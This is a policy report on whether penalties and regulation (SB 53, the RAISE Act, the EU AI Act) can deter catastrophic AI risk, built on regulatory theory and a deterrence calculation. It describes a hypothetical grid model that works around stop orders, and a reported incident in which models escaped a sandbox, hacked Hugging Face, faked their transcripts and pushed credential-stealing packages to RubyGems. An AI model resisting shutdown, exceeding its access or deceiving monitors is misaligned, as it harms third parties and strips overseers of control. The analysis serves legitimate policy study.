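# Whether Catastrophic AI Risk Is a Compliance Problem That Sanctions Can Address

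## The question and the kinds of firm regulators distinguish

Governments control dangerous industries largely by writing rules and penalizing firms that break them. They have regulated nuclear operators, airlines and drug makers this way for decades, and lawmakers have begun to do the same with artificial intelligence. Much of the new law concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a model could contribute to a catastrophe by helping someone build a weapon, for instance, or through loss of control, in which the system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot stop it in time. Whether the threat of punishment makes such events less likely depends partly on the law and partly on how companies come to do dangerous things.

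In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a model that balances supply and demand on electricity grids. During a cold January, the model starts making bad decisions. Engineers in the control room order it to stop, but it works around the order. By the time they cut it off by hand, much of a continent has gone six days without power and several thousand people are dead. Would heavier penalties have prevented this if they had already been in law?

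Whether a larger fine would have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model depends on what its managers knew and whether a rule forbade the release. The managers may have known that the model sometimes resisted orders to stop and that a rule forbade its release, but released it anyway because the likely fine was smaller than the profit. A larger fine might then have changed their minds. Or nobody at the company may have suspected anything, in which case the managers would have thought that the fine did not concern them, whatever its size. Or the managers may have known about the problem, judged the chance of trouble small, and broken no rule because none existed.

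Compliance means doing what a rule requires. A sanction is a penalty the state imposes for breaking a rule, from a warning or a fine to the suspension or loss of a licence. Deterrence means preventing a violation by making the expected penalty (roughly, its size times the chance of receiving it) exceed the expected gain. All three terms are defined by rules rather than harm, so a company can comply with every rule and still black out a continent, or miss a filing deadline every year without hurting anyone.

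### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known advice on when to punish a company and when to reason with it comes from *Responsive Regulation*, by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) advise regulators to begin with persuasion and move to harsher sanctions only if the firm does not cooperate. They draw this as an enforcement pyramid with persuasion at the base, followed by a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the licence and, at the tip, permanent revocation. The area of each layer represents its share of enforcement activity, so most cases never go beyond persuasion. The regulator also moves back down the pyramid when the firm starts to cooperate. This follows the game theory strategy of tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first, retaliates when the other player cheats, and forgives when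 cooperation resumes. Ayres and Braithwaite expect that the harsher the sanction at the tip, the less often a regulator will need to go beyond persuasion.

They mix the two approaches because managers have mixed motives. A firm that cares only about money will exploit a regulator who only persuades, while conscientious managers resent being treated as crooks, and some of them stop policing themselves. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow a rough estimate from Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20 percent of firms would comply with any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would comply as long as the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. This was an administrator's impression, not a measurement, but according to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bowles's Aphorism*, regulators have assumed for decades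 that most businesses will comply if somebody punishes the few that don't. Bowles had no category for firms that obey every rule and still cause a disaster.

The legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black have collected much of the criticism of the pyramid. Their most important point for this report, made in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2007), is that when the possible harm is catastrophic, climbing one step at a time may not be feasible and the regulator may have to start near the top. Tit-for-tat works because a firm behaves well when it expects to meet the regulator again. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails against a determined profit-maximizer whom the regulator meets only once. A frontier AI developer may well meet its regulator every month, but there might be only one release decision that matters, and a warning letter sent after the blackout would come too late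 to prevent the harm.

But Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion in industries where technology changes quickly, because detailed rules cannot keep up. Frontier AI seems to present both difficulties. A regulator who starts with severe sanctions may punish the breach of an outdated rule that misses the real hazard, while one who starts with persuasion may run out of time. Neither pair of authors settles which danger is worse, and the answer probably varies with the hazard.

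Some other criticisms of the pyramid also matter here. The sanction at the top can be too drastic for anyone to believe it will be used. Baldwin and Black give the example of revoking a major utility's licence, and a developer whose model ran hospitals and power grids might be protected in the same way. (Ayres and Braithwaite saw this problem, which is why they want many intermediate sanctions instead of one enormous one.) Returning to persuasion after punishment is also hard, because punishment damages the relationship on which persuasion depends. Where several agencies regulate the same field, a firm may not know whose demands to follow. Agencies often lack the staff, evidence or political backing to escalate at all. Baldwin and Black also report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that the scheme is unfair. Because the response depends on cooperation and not on the gravity of the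 offence, a cooperative firm that does widespread harm can be punished less than an uncooperative one that does little.

Another complaint is that the pyramid wastes effort on firms that do not respond to regulators, because competition or industry habits drive what they do. To avoid this, a regulator would need some way to identify those firms before starting.

### Why firms break rules

The political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz proposed the classification that most later writers start from, usually citing its 1984 version. They had interviewed American inspectors and managers in industries including oil refining, trucking and nursing homes, and heard three explanations of why firms break the law.

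One kind of firm is the amoral calculator, which breaks a rule when it expects to profit from doing so. Such an AI developer would skip a mandatory safety test if the fine were less than the revenue from launching a month earlier. The regulator should act like a police officer toward this kind of firm, inspecting often, distrusting excuses and making violations expensive.

The political citizen generally obeys the law but resists rules it thinks unreasonable. For example, a developer might refuse to send an agency its full test records because its security staff believe the agency's computers are easy to break into. This would violate a reporting rule, and an amoral calculator might offer the same excuse. But if the belief is sincere and perhaps correct, a fine will mostly produce a lawsuit. Kagan and Scholz argue that the regulator should instead act like a politician by listening, explaining,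 bargaining, and changing the rule if the firm turns out to be right.

An organizationally incompetent firm means to comply but fails through poor management, staffing or communication. Our developer might have a sound testing policy, for example, but two teams each believe the other tested the final version of the model. Such a firm needs the regulator to act as a consultant. Scholz later gave this kind of failure more weight than the early economic models of deterrence had. In *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, Scholz (1997) argues that busy managers deal with whatever is most pressing, while the risk elsewhere in the business can rise to a level they would reject if they looked at it. He thinks such errors are especially likely where warning signs are rare and hard to interpret, as they are for accidents that are rare but very damaging. Catastrophic hazards fit that description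 closely, so a company can neglect a danger that would ruin it even though no one decided the risk was worth taking.

The classification matters because the wrong response does damage. Advising an amoral calculator wastes time and changes nothing. Punishing a political citizen can turn a dispute over one rule into general hostility. Even a large fine does not show an incompetent firm how to comply, for example by telling it which team should run a required test. The sociologist Diane Vaughan has attacked the amoral-calculator model itself as an account of how disasters happen.

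In 1995, Baldwin classified firms differently, by whether they intend to comply and whether they are well informed, which gives four combinations. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation*, show why both questions matter with an example of two ill-informed firms that a regulator has scored as equally risky. One intends to comply and will probably respond to an educational programme. The other does not, so education is unlikely to help and the regulator may have to threaten it. The regulator can use the risk score to judge how urgently to act, but the score gives very little indication of what to do.

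Braithwaite, in 2002 work that Baldwin and Black summarize, matched responses to types of firm more bluntly. The regulator still begins by negotiating. After that, virtuous firms get persuasion and restorative justice (meetings at which the offender and the people affected agree on how to repair the damage), rational firms get deterrence, and incompetent or irrational firms get incapacitation. Incapacitation means taking away a firm's ability to do harm, for example by revoking its licence. This is much harsher on incompetence than Kagan and Scholz were, and harsher than the 1992 book, in which Ayres and Braithwaite would first press an incompetent management to accept a consultant's advice. The versions are compatible if one reads incapacitation as the remedy for firms that advice has failed to improve. But where one mistake could kill thousands of people, there is a case for suspending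 an incompetent firm before the advice has had time to work.

Incapacitation also prevents harm differently from deterrence. A fine works only if someone at the firm foresees it, connects it with a decision and decides differently as a result. A suspended licence keeps the grid model off the market whether its makers are greedy, muddled or sincere, but the regulator has to recognize in advance which firm or model to stop.

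### The firm that breaks no rule

Kagan and Scholz set out to explain violations, and they did it well enough that people now apply their three types to corporate danger in general. But a well-meaning firm facing an unknown hazard, a danger that its decision-makers do not recognize, need not fit any of the three. It is not calculating, because it does not know there is anything to calculate, and it does not think a rule unreasonable. It is incompetent if it does less than a well-run firm would have done, but even a well-run firm can release a dangerous product.

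Such a firm may be breaking no rule, because legislators write rules about dangers they have heard of. If nobody has heard of this one, the standard regulatory roles have little to offer. The police officer finds no offence, and the politician has no disagreement to settle. The firm most resembles Baldwin's well-intentioned but ill-informed firm. The remedy for that firm is education, but the consultant cannot educate a firm about a danger that nobody knows about.

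Scholz describes something very similar in innovations whose harms come to light only after the product is in use. He calls this the least understood problem in his account of corporate error. Companies generally discover how to make money from an innovation long before anyone discovers what damage it does. Knowledge of the damage and how to prevent it is also often a public good, because once one company has paid to discover it, competitors can use it for free. So each company has a reason to investigate less than would be best for society. The remedies he mentions are approval before sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration requires for prescription drugs, and the threat of large lawsuits afterwards. Both are meant to make companies look for dangers, rather than to stop them from doing what they already know is wrong.

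The best argument against treating ignorance as a complete excuse is that a firm chooses how much to spend looking for hazards, even though it doesn't choose which ones it misses. If penalties can influence that spending, they may matter even where the hazard is unknown. They will do so only if the people who set the testing budget expect penalties for hazards the tests would have found.

### Four levels of knowledge

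"The company did not know" can describe very different situations. The grid model can illustrate all of them. In each, the fault is that after several weeks of continuous running, the model starts to treat a stop order as one more disturbance to work around.

Suppose that no researcher has seen a model show this hazard and no theory predicts it. The developer has run every test that specialists know of, including stop orders on the first, tenth and twentieth days, and the model has obeyed each time. A regulator with unlimited powers and the same knowledge would have approved the release. A heavier fine for releasing models that resist stop orders would not have prevented it, because everyone concerned believes that this model obeys them.

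Now suppose that researchers know of the hazard but the firm does not. Two years earlier, a university group trained small models to keep a simulated network running and published its finding that, given enough time, some of them learned to evade shutdown. Nobody at the firm read the paper, because the staff who followed such work had left and their manager had not replaced them. A consultant would have been useful, and so would a rule requiring developers to test for published failures. If the firm is later sued for negligence, it will be liable only if it took less care than the law requires, so the argument will be about whether a careful developer would have known of the paper.

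Someone inside the firm may instead know of the hazard while the people deciding on the release do not. For example, an engineer reports that the model ignored a stop order in two of forty long test runs. A colleague closes the report as a timing error, and the committee that approves releases receives a one-page summary marked "passed". A court might hold that the company knew, because one of its employees did, but the committee had no more reason to delay the release than if the engineer had never looked. This is ordinary organizational incompetence. A larger penalty helps only if it leads someone to fix how bad news reaches the committee, and it could also lead the engineer's manager to prefer that nothing be written down.

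Finally, the decision-makers may know of the hazard and proceed anyway, which makes it an accepted risk. The committee reads the engineer's report, puts the chance of a serious accident at one in 500 a year, and approves the release because a competitor will launch within weeks. If the committee knows that a rule forbids releasing a model that fails a stop test, the release is also a willful violation, and the committee looks like an amoral calculator (or a political citizen, if its members sincerely think that the rule demands too much). Without such a rule, the same decision is lawful. Economists' account of deterrence fits the willful violation well, but legislation is needed before any sanction can apply to the lawful release.

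The boundaries are less clear than the example suggests. The line between what science does not know and what the firm does not know is especially hard to draw for frontier AI, because the developer is often the only party with full access to its model. If the company does not run the six-week test, nobody else can, and the hazard stays unknown to science. A company in this position should have to explain where it looked before it can claim that a hazard was unknown. Knowledge also comes in degrees. The committee might know that models sometimes resist shutdown but have no evidence either way about this one. The one-in-500 figure would be close to a guess. Black and Baldwin make a similar point about regulators, who often deal with events too rare to yield reliable probabilities and then express their judgments as scores that hide their uncertainty.

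### Whether regulators can tell the types apart

An obvious objection to sorting firms by type is that a firm is many people. Ayres and Braithwaite press this objection harder than most critics, drawing on Braithwaite's fieldwork with inspectors of nursing homes and coal mines. Inspectors disagreed about one nursing-home administrator, who wept when they reported their findings and insisted that she cared about her patients. Braithwaite watched her for three days and saw a caring manager, a dictatorial one and an economically rational one. In the mines, safety directors would privately tell the inspector that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the file that proved it. Such a company employs both people who want to comply and people who refuse to. Baldwin and Black also cite 1994 research on nursing homes that questioned whether the reasons Kagan and Scholz give for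 why firms break rules are distinct.

A firm's attitude can also change with the situation. Black and Baldwin describe a firm that is secretive and defiant while the regulator is looking for violations but fully compliant once it has found one. An AI developer could easily be virtuous about weapons research, calculating about release dates and incompetent at keeping records at the same time.

Ayres and Braithwaite found that managers show inspectors their most responsible side, and that inspectors encourage this. One inspector explained that when she tells a nursing home proprietor that they both want good care for the residents, he can hardly reply that he cares only about profits. Ayres and Braithwaite regard this as mostly good, since a manager who has promised something in his better moments may feel bound to deliver it. That may be right for nursing homes, where the inspector will be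 back to check, but this behavior is more worrying when the possible harms are rare and very large. If regulators punish accepted risks severely and forgive unknown hazards, any company that has accepted a risk will want to claim afterwards that nobody could have foreseen it.

Baldwin and Black report a reply to part of this argument. They use the term "target-analytic" for approaches, such as Kagan and Scholz's, in which the regulator studies firms first and fits its response to what it finds. The argument for them is that if inexpensive research shows that a particular problem comes mainly from firms that ignore advice, the regulator saves time by starting higher up the pyramid. On this view, sorting firms only has to work better than starting at the bottom with all of them.

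Ayres and Braithwaite would answer that regulators don't need to sort firms. They think tit-for-tat suits both the saint and the profiteer, because a firm's response to the regulator's first approach shows how the regulator should make the second. They warn against deciding too early that a firm is incorrigible. The disagreement depends on how much harm could result from finding out by trying. With a nursing home, the harm is usually some months of poor care, which is serious, but with the grid model it could be the blackout. The target-analytic side therefore seems to have the stronger argument for catastrophic hazards. Its approach is also more practical for frontier AI, because few companies train frontier models and a regulator could study each one closely. British fisheries inspectors, in Baldwin and Black's example, have the resources to check only a very small proportion of vessels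 and landings. But Black and Baldwin think it is extremely hard to predict how much an intervention will reduce a risk when the risk is rare and unusual and the regulator seldom deals with the firm. Frequent contact with a developer would help, but the regulator would still have few similar cases to learn from.

A more modest use of the typologies avoids some of these problems. Kagan and Scholz wanted enforcement to follow the cause of each violation, although they thought technical, bureaucratic and political constraints made this difficult. For the grid model, regulators would leave aside whether the developer is a good company and ask who knew about the stop orders and what they did in response. Regulators could answer that question from records, at least if the engineer wrote her report.

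### The conditions a penalty has to meet

Economists' early models of deterrence leave out all these complications. According to Scholz, they assume that corporations are fully informed and pursue their own advantage, that statutes define misconduct unambiguously, that legal punishment is the main reason firms comply, and that enforcement agencies detect and punish misconduct as well as their resources allow. After two decades of testing such models, Scholz still considered them important where these assumptions hold, but had come to think the models cover a very small part of the whole picture.

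Turned around, the assumptions give a short list of what has to be true before a penalty can prevent a given harm:

1. A rule covers the hazard.
2. The firm sees the hazard, which in practice means that the people deciding see it.
3. The firm can act on what it sees.
4. The penalty, allowing for the chance of escaping it, outweighs the gain from going ahead.

The third condition is easy to overlook because the simple models assume it. A developer may know that its model resists stop orders and have no reliable way to train the tendency out. It can still decline to release the model, but complying then means giving up the whole product rather than paying for a repair, which makes the fourth condition much harder to meet. The developer's ability to act may also end early, because once customers depend on the model to keep the power on, withdrawing it overnight could cause the blackout that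 everyone wants to avoid.

Every condition is necessary, so strengthening one does not make up for the absence of another. Doubling the fine strengthens only the fourth, and it will not help if the committee has never heard of the fault or if the law does not cover stop orders.

A legislator can, however, choose whether a rule imposes an outcome duty or a process duty. An outcome duty is a duty not to cause a given harm or exceed a given level of risk. For example, a law might forbid the release of any model that resists a stop order. A process duty requires a step that somebody can check, such as keeping the model running for six weeks and then trying to stop it. The developer always knows whether it ran the test, so the second condition holds for the test even where it fails for the hazard, and an ordinary fine may be enough to get the test done. But the test will prevent the blackout only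 if the rule requires a long enough run, six weeks rather than three days.

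## What AI laws punish and what they leave lawful

Not every hazard is covered by a rule. In *The Character of Harms*, Malcolm Sparrow, who trains regulators at Harvard's Kennedy School, advises agencies to pick a specific harm and work on reducing it. Only some of the harms in his examples involve lawbreaking. In one that does, lakeside owners in central Florida were illegally filling in the shoreline and tearing out plants to make beaches, which endangered the water. State officials counted 94 violations. An information campaign persuaded owners to repair 90 of them, and officials resolved the other four through enforcement.

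Baby-walkers, by contrast, were legal, although in the early 1990s they sent roughly 25,000 American infants a year to emergency departments, many after falls down stairs. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission accepted that it could not justify a ban, so there was no offence to punish. Instead, it worked on a revised voluntary standard for manufacturers, with design changes that made walkers less likely to tip over the edge of a stair. By 2005 the number of injuries had fallen to 2,600.

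Conduct can therefore be harmful and illegal, like the beach-building, or harmful but lawful, like selling the old baby-walkers. It can also be illegal but harmless. California, for instance, requires AI developers to publish the languages each new model supports, and a company that forgot to do so would break the law without hurting anybody. Sanctions apply only to illegal conduct, whether or not it does harm.

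A harmless breach can still be a useful warning. Sparrow reports that nearly every train collision or derailment in the Netherlands happened after a train illegally passed a red signal, so the authorities could work to prevent accidents by reducing that one offence. A rule about AI testing or paperwork would be equally valuable if breaches of it regularly came before serious accidents, but frontier AI is too new for anyone to know which breaches do.

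### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

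These are process duties. SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, set a maximum level of risk or require developers to get permission before a release. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This leaves out hazards that nobody could have known about. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

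The developer of the grid model could easily satisfy SB 53. It could publish a framework that promises to test stop orders over three days, run the tests, publish a summary and release the model. After the blackout began, it would have 24 hours to warn the authorities of any imminent danger to life and 15 days to file a report. If it met both deadlines, it would owe no penalty under SB 53, even though the blackout killed several thousand people. The victims' families could still sue under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

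For most violations, the state does not have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the law. A missing document is a violation whatever the reason. But the 15-day reporting period for an incident starts only when the developer discovers it. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement would not qualify.

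The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, amendments weakened the bill by cutting the maximum from $10 million, limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and adding the good-faith exception. One million dollars is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to the penalty. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but the statute has no rule for counting violations.

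SB 53 does bar developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no rule. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and share them with officers and directors at least once a quarter. That could have helped the engineer whose report on the grid model never reached the release committee, although a quarterly summary might have arrived after the release.

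New York and Illinois have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act differs by raising the penalty for repeat violations. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and an expected start in January 2027. The higher penalty gives a repeat offender more reason to file its reports, but most of the law's duties still concern documents.

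The European Union's AI Act imposes broader duties and much larger fines. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They must evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; keep the models secure; and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in annual sales would be €600 million.

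| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, summarize risk assessments, report incidents | Evaluate models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure models, report incidents |
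| Kind of duty | Process | Mostly process, plus a broad duty to mitigate risk |
| Knowledge or fault | Not needed for missing documents; good-faith exception for misleading statements | Intent or negligence needed for a fine |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
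| Enforcer | State attorney general | European Commission |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack with their usual safeguards switched off. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials decided the intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

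They were clearly right about most of the statute. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, loss of control and tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third, harm from a catastrophic risk, counts only if the incident is very large. Nobody has suggested that the intrusion injured anyone or did $1 billion in damage.

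The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That looks too broad, because the exclusion applies only to deception and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, some of the agents successfully faked their transcripts, which looks a lot like deceiving the people who monitor them.

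It is still unclear whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI thinks no developer can make that judgment with confidence. It also points out that SB 53 covered the internal model mainly responsible only if that model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which public information does not confirm. The state's conclusion seems defensible, though the text of the law did not require it.

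Failing to report the intrusion to California would therefore probably have been lawful. The intrusion itself could still have been a crime. A person who did the same thing would be in serious legal trouble, but nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI sees an arguable case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, but expects it to raise difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility.

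OpenAI made the intrusion public anyway. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information.

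That definition closely fits what happened to Hugging Face, but it would miss the grid model, which ignores a stop order without stealing anything. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a wider list that includes any circumvention of a developer's controls and any disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not harm results. It would also let officials add categories without waiting for the legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered a state agency to recommend amendments. If they follow OpenAI's wording, California's rule will cover a repeat of the Hugging Face incident but may miss a different kind of accident.

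### The missing risk tiers

The second test of SB 53 concerns documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that the law requires, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offense, weapons from chemical to nuclear, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full version, and, in September, GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

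OpenAI says it is confident it has complied, and that the May document explains how its existing safety practices line up with legal requirements. It did publish evaluations under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and it gave Astra that policy's highest cyber rating, "critical". The Midas Project replies that the older policy contains no assessment for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's own incidents had just brought to public attention.

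On the published facts, the Midas Project seems to have the stronger argument. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, and a different document that omits one of the four promised categories is a poor substitute. But OpenAI may have assessed loss of control without publishing a tier, and a court might treat that as a minor breach or none. The reason for the omission is also unclear. OpenAI may have thought the tiers redundant, or nobody may have checked the May document against the release plan. Kagan and Scholz would recommend a different response to a deliberate omission than to an oversight.

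If the allegation is correct, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million for three violations. That is a small sum for the company, but a penalty can prevent this sort of breach. OpenAI knew what it had promised, could easily check whether it had published the tiers, and could have published them at modest expense. The intrusion damaged another company but probably created no duty to report under SB 53. Omitting the tiers may be illegal, though nobody has shown that it made Astra more dangerous. Judging whether the omission mattered would require knowing what the missing assessment would have found.

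### Europe's research exemption

OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the EU's AI Act plainly required this. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A deadly blackout would qualify, but an intrusion into a software company might not, because "property" here appears to mean physical objects.

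The Commission's guidelines and the voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but neither binds the courts. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident, and the Institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

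There is also a dispute about whether the Act applies to internal testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the exemption put such testing outside the Act. The wording gives them some support, since a hacking evaluation of a model that the company never intends to sell looks like the kind of activity Article 2 describes.

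There are also arguments that the Act covers the incident. It requires providers to test their models adversarially, so it would be strange if an accident during such a test fell outside the regulator's remit. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the intrusion, was released publicly on July 9, while the incident was under way. In the Institute's view, this brings the incident within the Act, and the report must then cover every model that played a significant part, including the internal one. Some legal scholars go further and argue that a model intended for the European market must comply from the start of its development, even though enforcement cannot begin until launch.

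The exemption in Article 2 also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That might help the Commission, but a model that gets onto the internet against its developer's wishes is not obviously being tested there. Most of these arguments also depend on the model being on the market or on its way to it. An accident involving only internal models could still fall outside the Act, even if the damage occurred in Europe.

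The Commission may soon have to take a position on the exemption. On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Even if the Commission finds a violation, the EU courts will ultimately decide what the exemption covers.

### When developers write their own rules

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) makes a good case for letting developers write the safety plans. It argues that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that governments know too little to write detailed rules yet. Under SB 53, developers therefore design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed something similar in 1992, but their version required a regulator to approve a firm's rules before they took effect,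 which SB 53 does not.

Without an approval step, a company can comply fully and still be dangerous. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer sets risk thresholds, applies safeguards and decides whether to release a model, but it does not require the thresholds to be low or the safeguards to work. A developer breaks the law if it promises six weeks of stop tests and runs only four, but not if it promises three days and runs all three. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

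A developer can also lower its standards later, provided it publishes any materially changed framework and a justification within 30 days. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangerous limits. This does not prove that SB 53 caused the changes, but the law would have allowed them, and a company that expects penalties for broken promises has some reason to promise less.

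Publication does put some pressure on developers, because customers, journalists and rivals can compare frameworks, and a plan much weaker than the rest would be embarrassing. The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had to publish its promises. This pressure works best on weaknesses that outsiders can recognize. If every developer tests stop orders for three days, nobody reading the frameworks will notice that six weeks would have been safer.

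### Broad duties

A legislature could avoid much of this by imposing a general duty to prevent serious harm. The AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, for example, does not depend on anyone having listed stop orders in advance. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, told KQED after the intrusion that SB 53 was still a strong law. By September, Pho reports, he was saying that Newsom should have chosen the original bill.

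A general duty does not specify what a company has to do. Regulators therefore tend to apply a negligence standard and punish only a lack of due diligence. A firm that followed reasonable procedures is not punished, even if its product does terrible damage. The AI Act adopts this standard by allowing fines only for intentional or negligent violations.

Autonomous systems may widen the gap. Reed, Austria and colleagues point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that regulation normally assumes people in a firm can foresee and control the risks of its activities. Legal responsibility for a faulty machine, or for a human agent, likewise depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions the firm took. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who suggests that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system reaches its decisions.

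Even so, a duty of care would cover much more than SB 53 does. The developer of the grid model would probably be liable for overlooking the published research on shutdown or for wrongly closing the engineer's report. The biggest change would be for a committee that knowingly accepted a one-in-500 annual chance of a blackout. SB 53 would allow that decision as long as the company's framework did. Under a duty of care, if the blackout would kill 3,000 people, a court could find it unreasonable to risk an average of six deaths a year to launch a few weeks earlier.

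A duty of care would make no difference if nobody could have known about the fault. It might also achieve less than expected in an industry with only a few companies, because courts often judge care partly by what competitors do. If all of them test for three days, any one of them can argue that a careful company tests for three days.

Regulators can also act against lawful dangers without sanctions, as the baby-walker commission did. *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, a dissertation on harmful but legal conduct, found that almost all the regulators it examined intervene in ways that do not rely on their enforcement powers. A regulator could ask the grid developer to run a longer test even if no rule required one. But the company could refuse, and somebody would first have to suspect that three days was too short. The baby-walker commission knew where to look because there were about 25,000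 injuries a year.

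## How a penalty changes a firm's spending on precautions

Suppose a legislature closed these gaps and made the developer of the grid model pay a penalty for any blackout it caused. How large would the penalty have to be for the developer to spend money on preventing one?

Economists usually begin with a model that Gary Becker published in 1968, in an article reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). The model assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Offenders may have the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. The state can influence those costs by changing the chance of punishment and its size. Someone who cares only about the average result multiplies the two, so a 20 percent chance of a $1,000 fine deters them as well as a certain fine of $200.

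A company that skips a safety precaution makes a similar bet, but the penalty depends on two uncertain events. The company saves the cost of the precaution immediately and pays the penalty only if an accident happens and the state then manages to punish it.

### The basic calculation

Suppose the developer could install an independent cut-off to disconnect the model from the grid, with engineers on duty day and night to operate it. This would cost $40 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a serious blackout from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The state punishes the developer after 80 percent of such blackouts and cannot prove what caused the rest. Assume for now that the law imposes strict liability, so the developer owes the penalty however careful it was, and that the developer's managers care only about average costs.

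With a penalty of $600 million, the company would pay an average of $9.6 million a year without the cut-off (2 percent of 80 percent of $600 million) and $2.4 million with it. The cut-off therefore saves $7.2 million a year in penalties but costs $40 million. A company that considers only these amounts will not install it, even though the penalty is 600 times the maximum for one violation under California's SB 53.

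In general, the company buys a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < (believed fall in the probability of an accident) × (chance of being punished) × (penalty)

The smallest penalty that works is the cost divided by the other two numbers. Here that is $40 million divided by 0.015 and then by 0.8, or about $3.3 billion.

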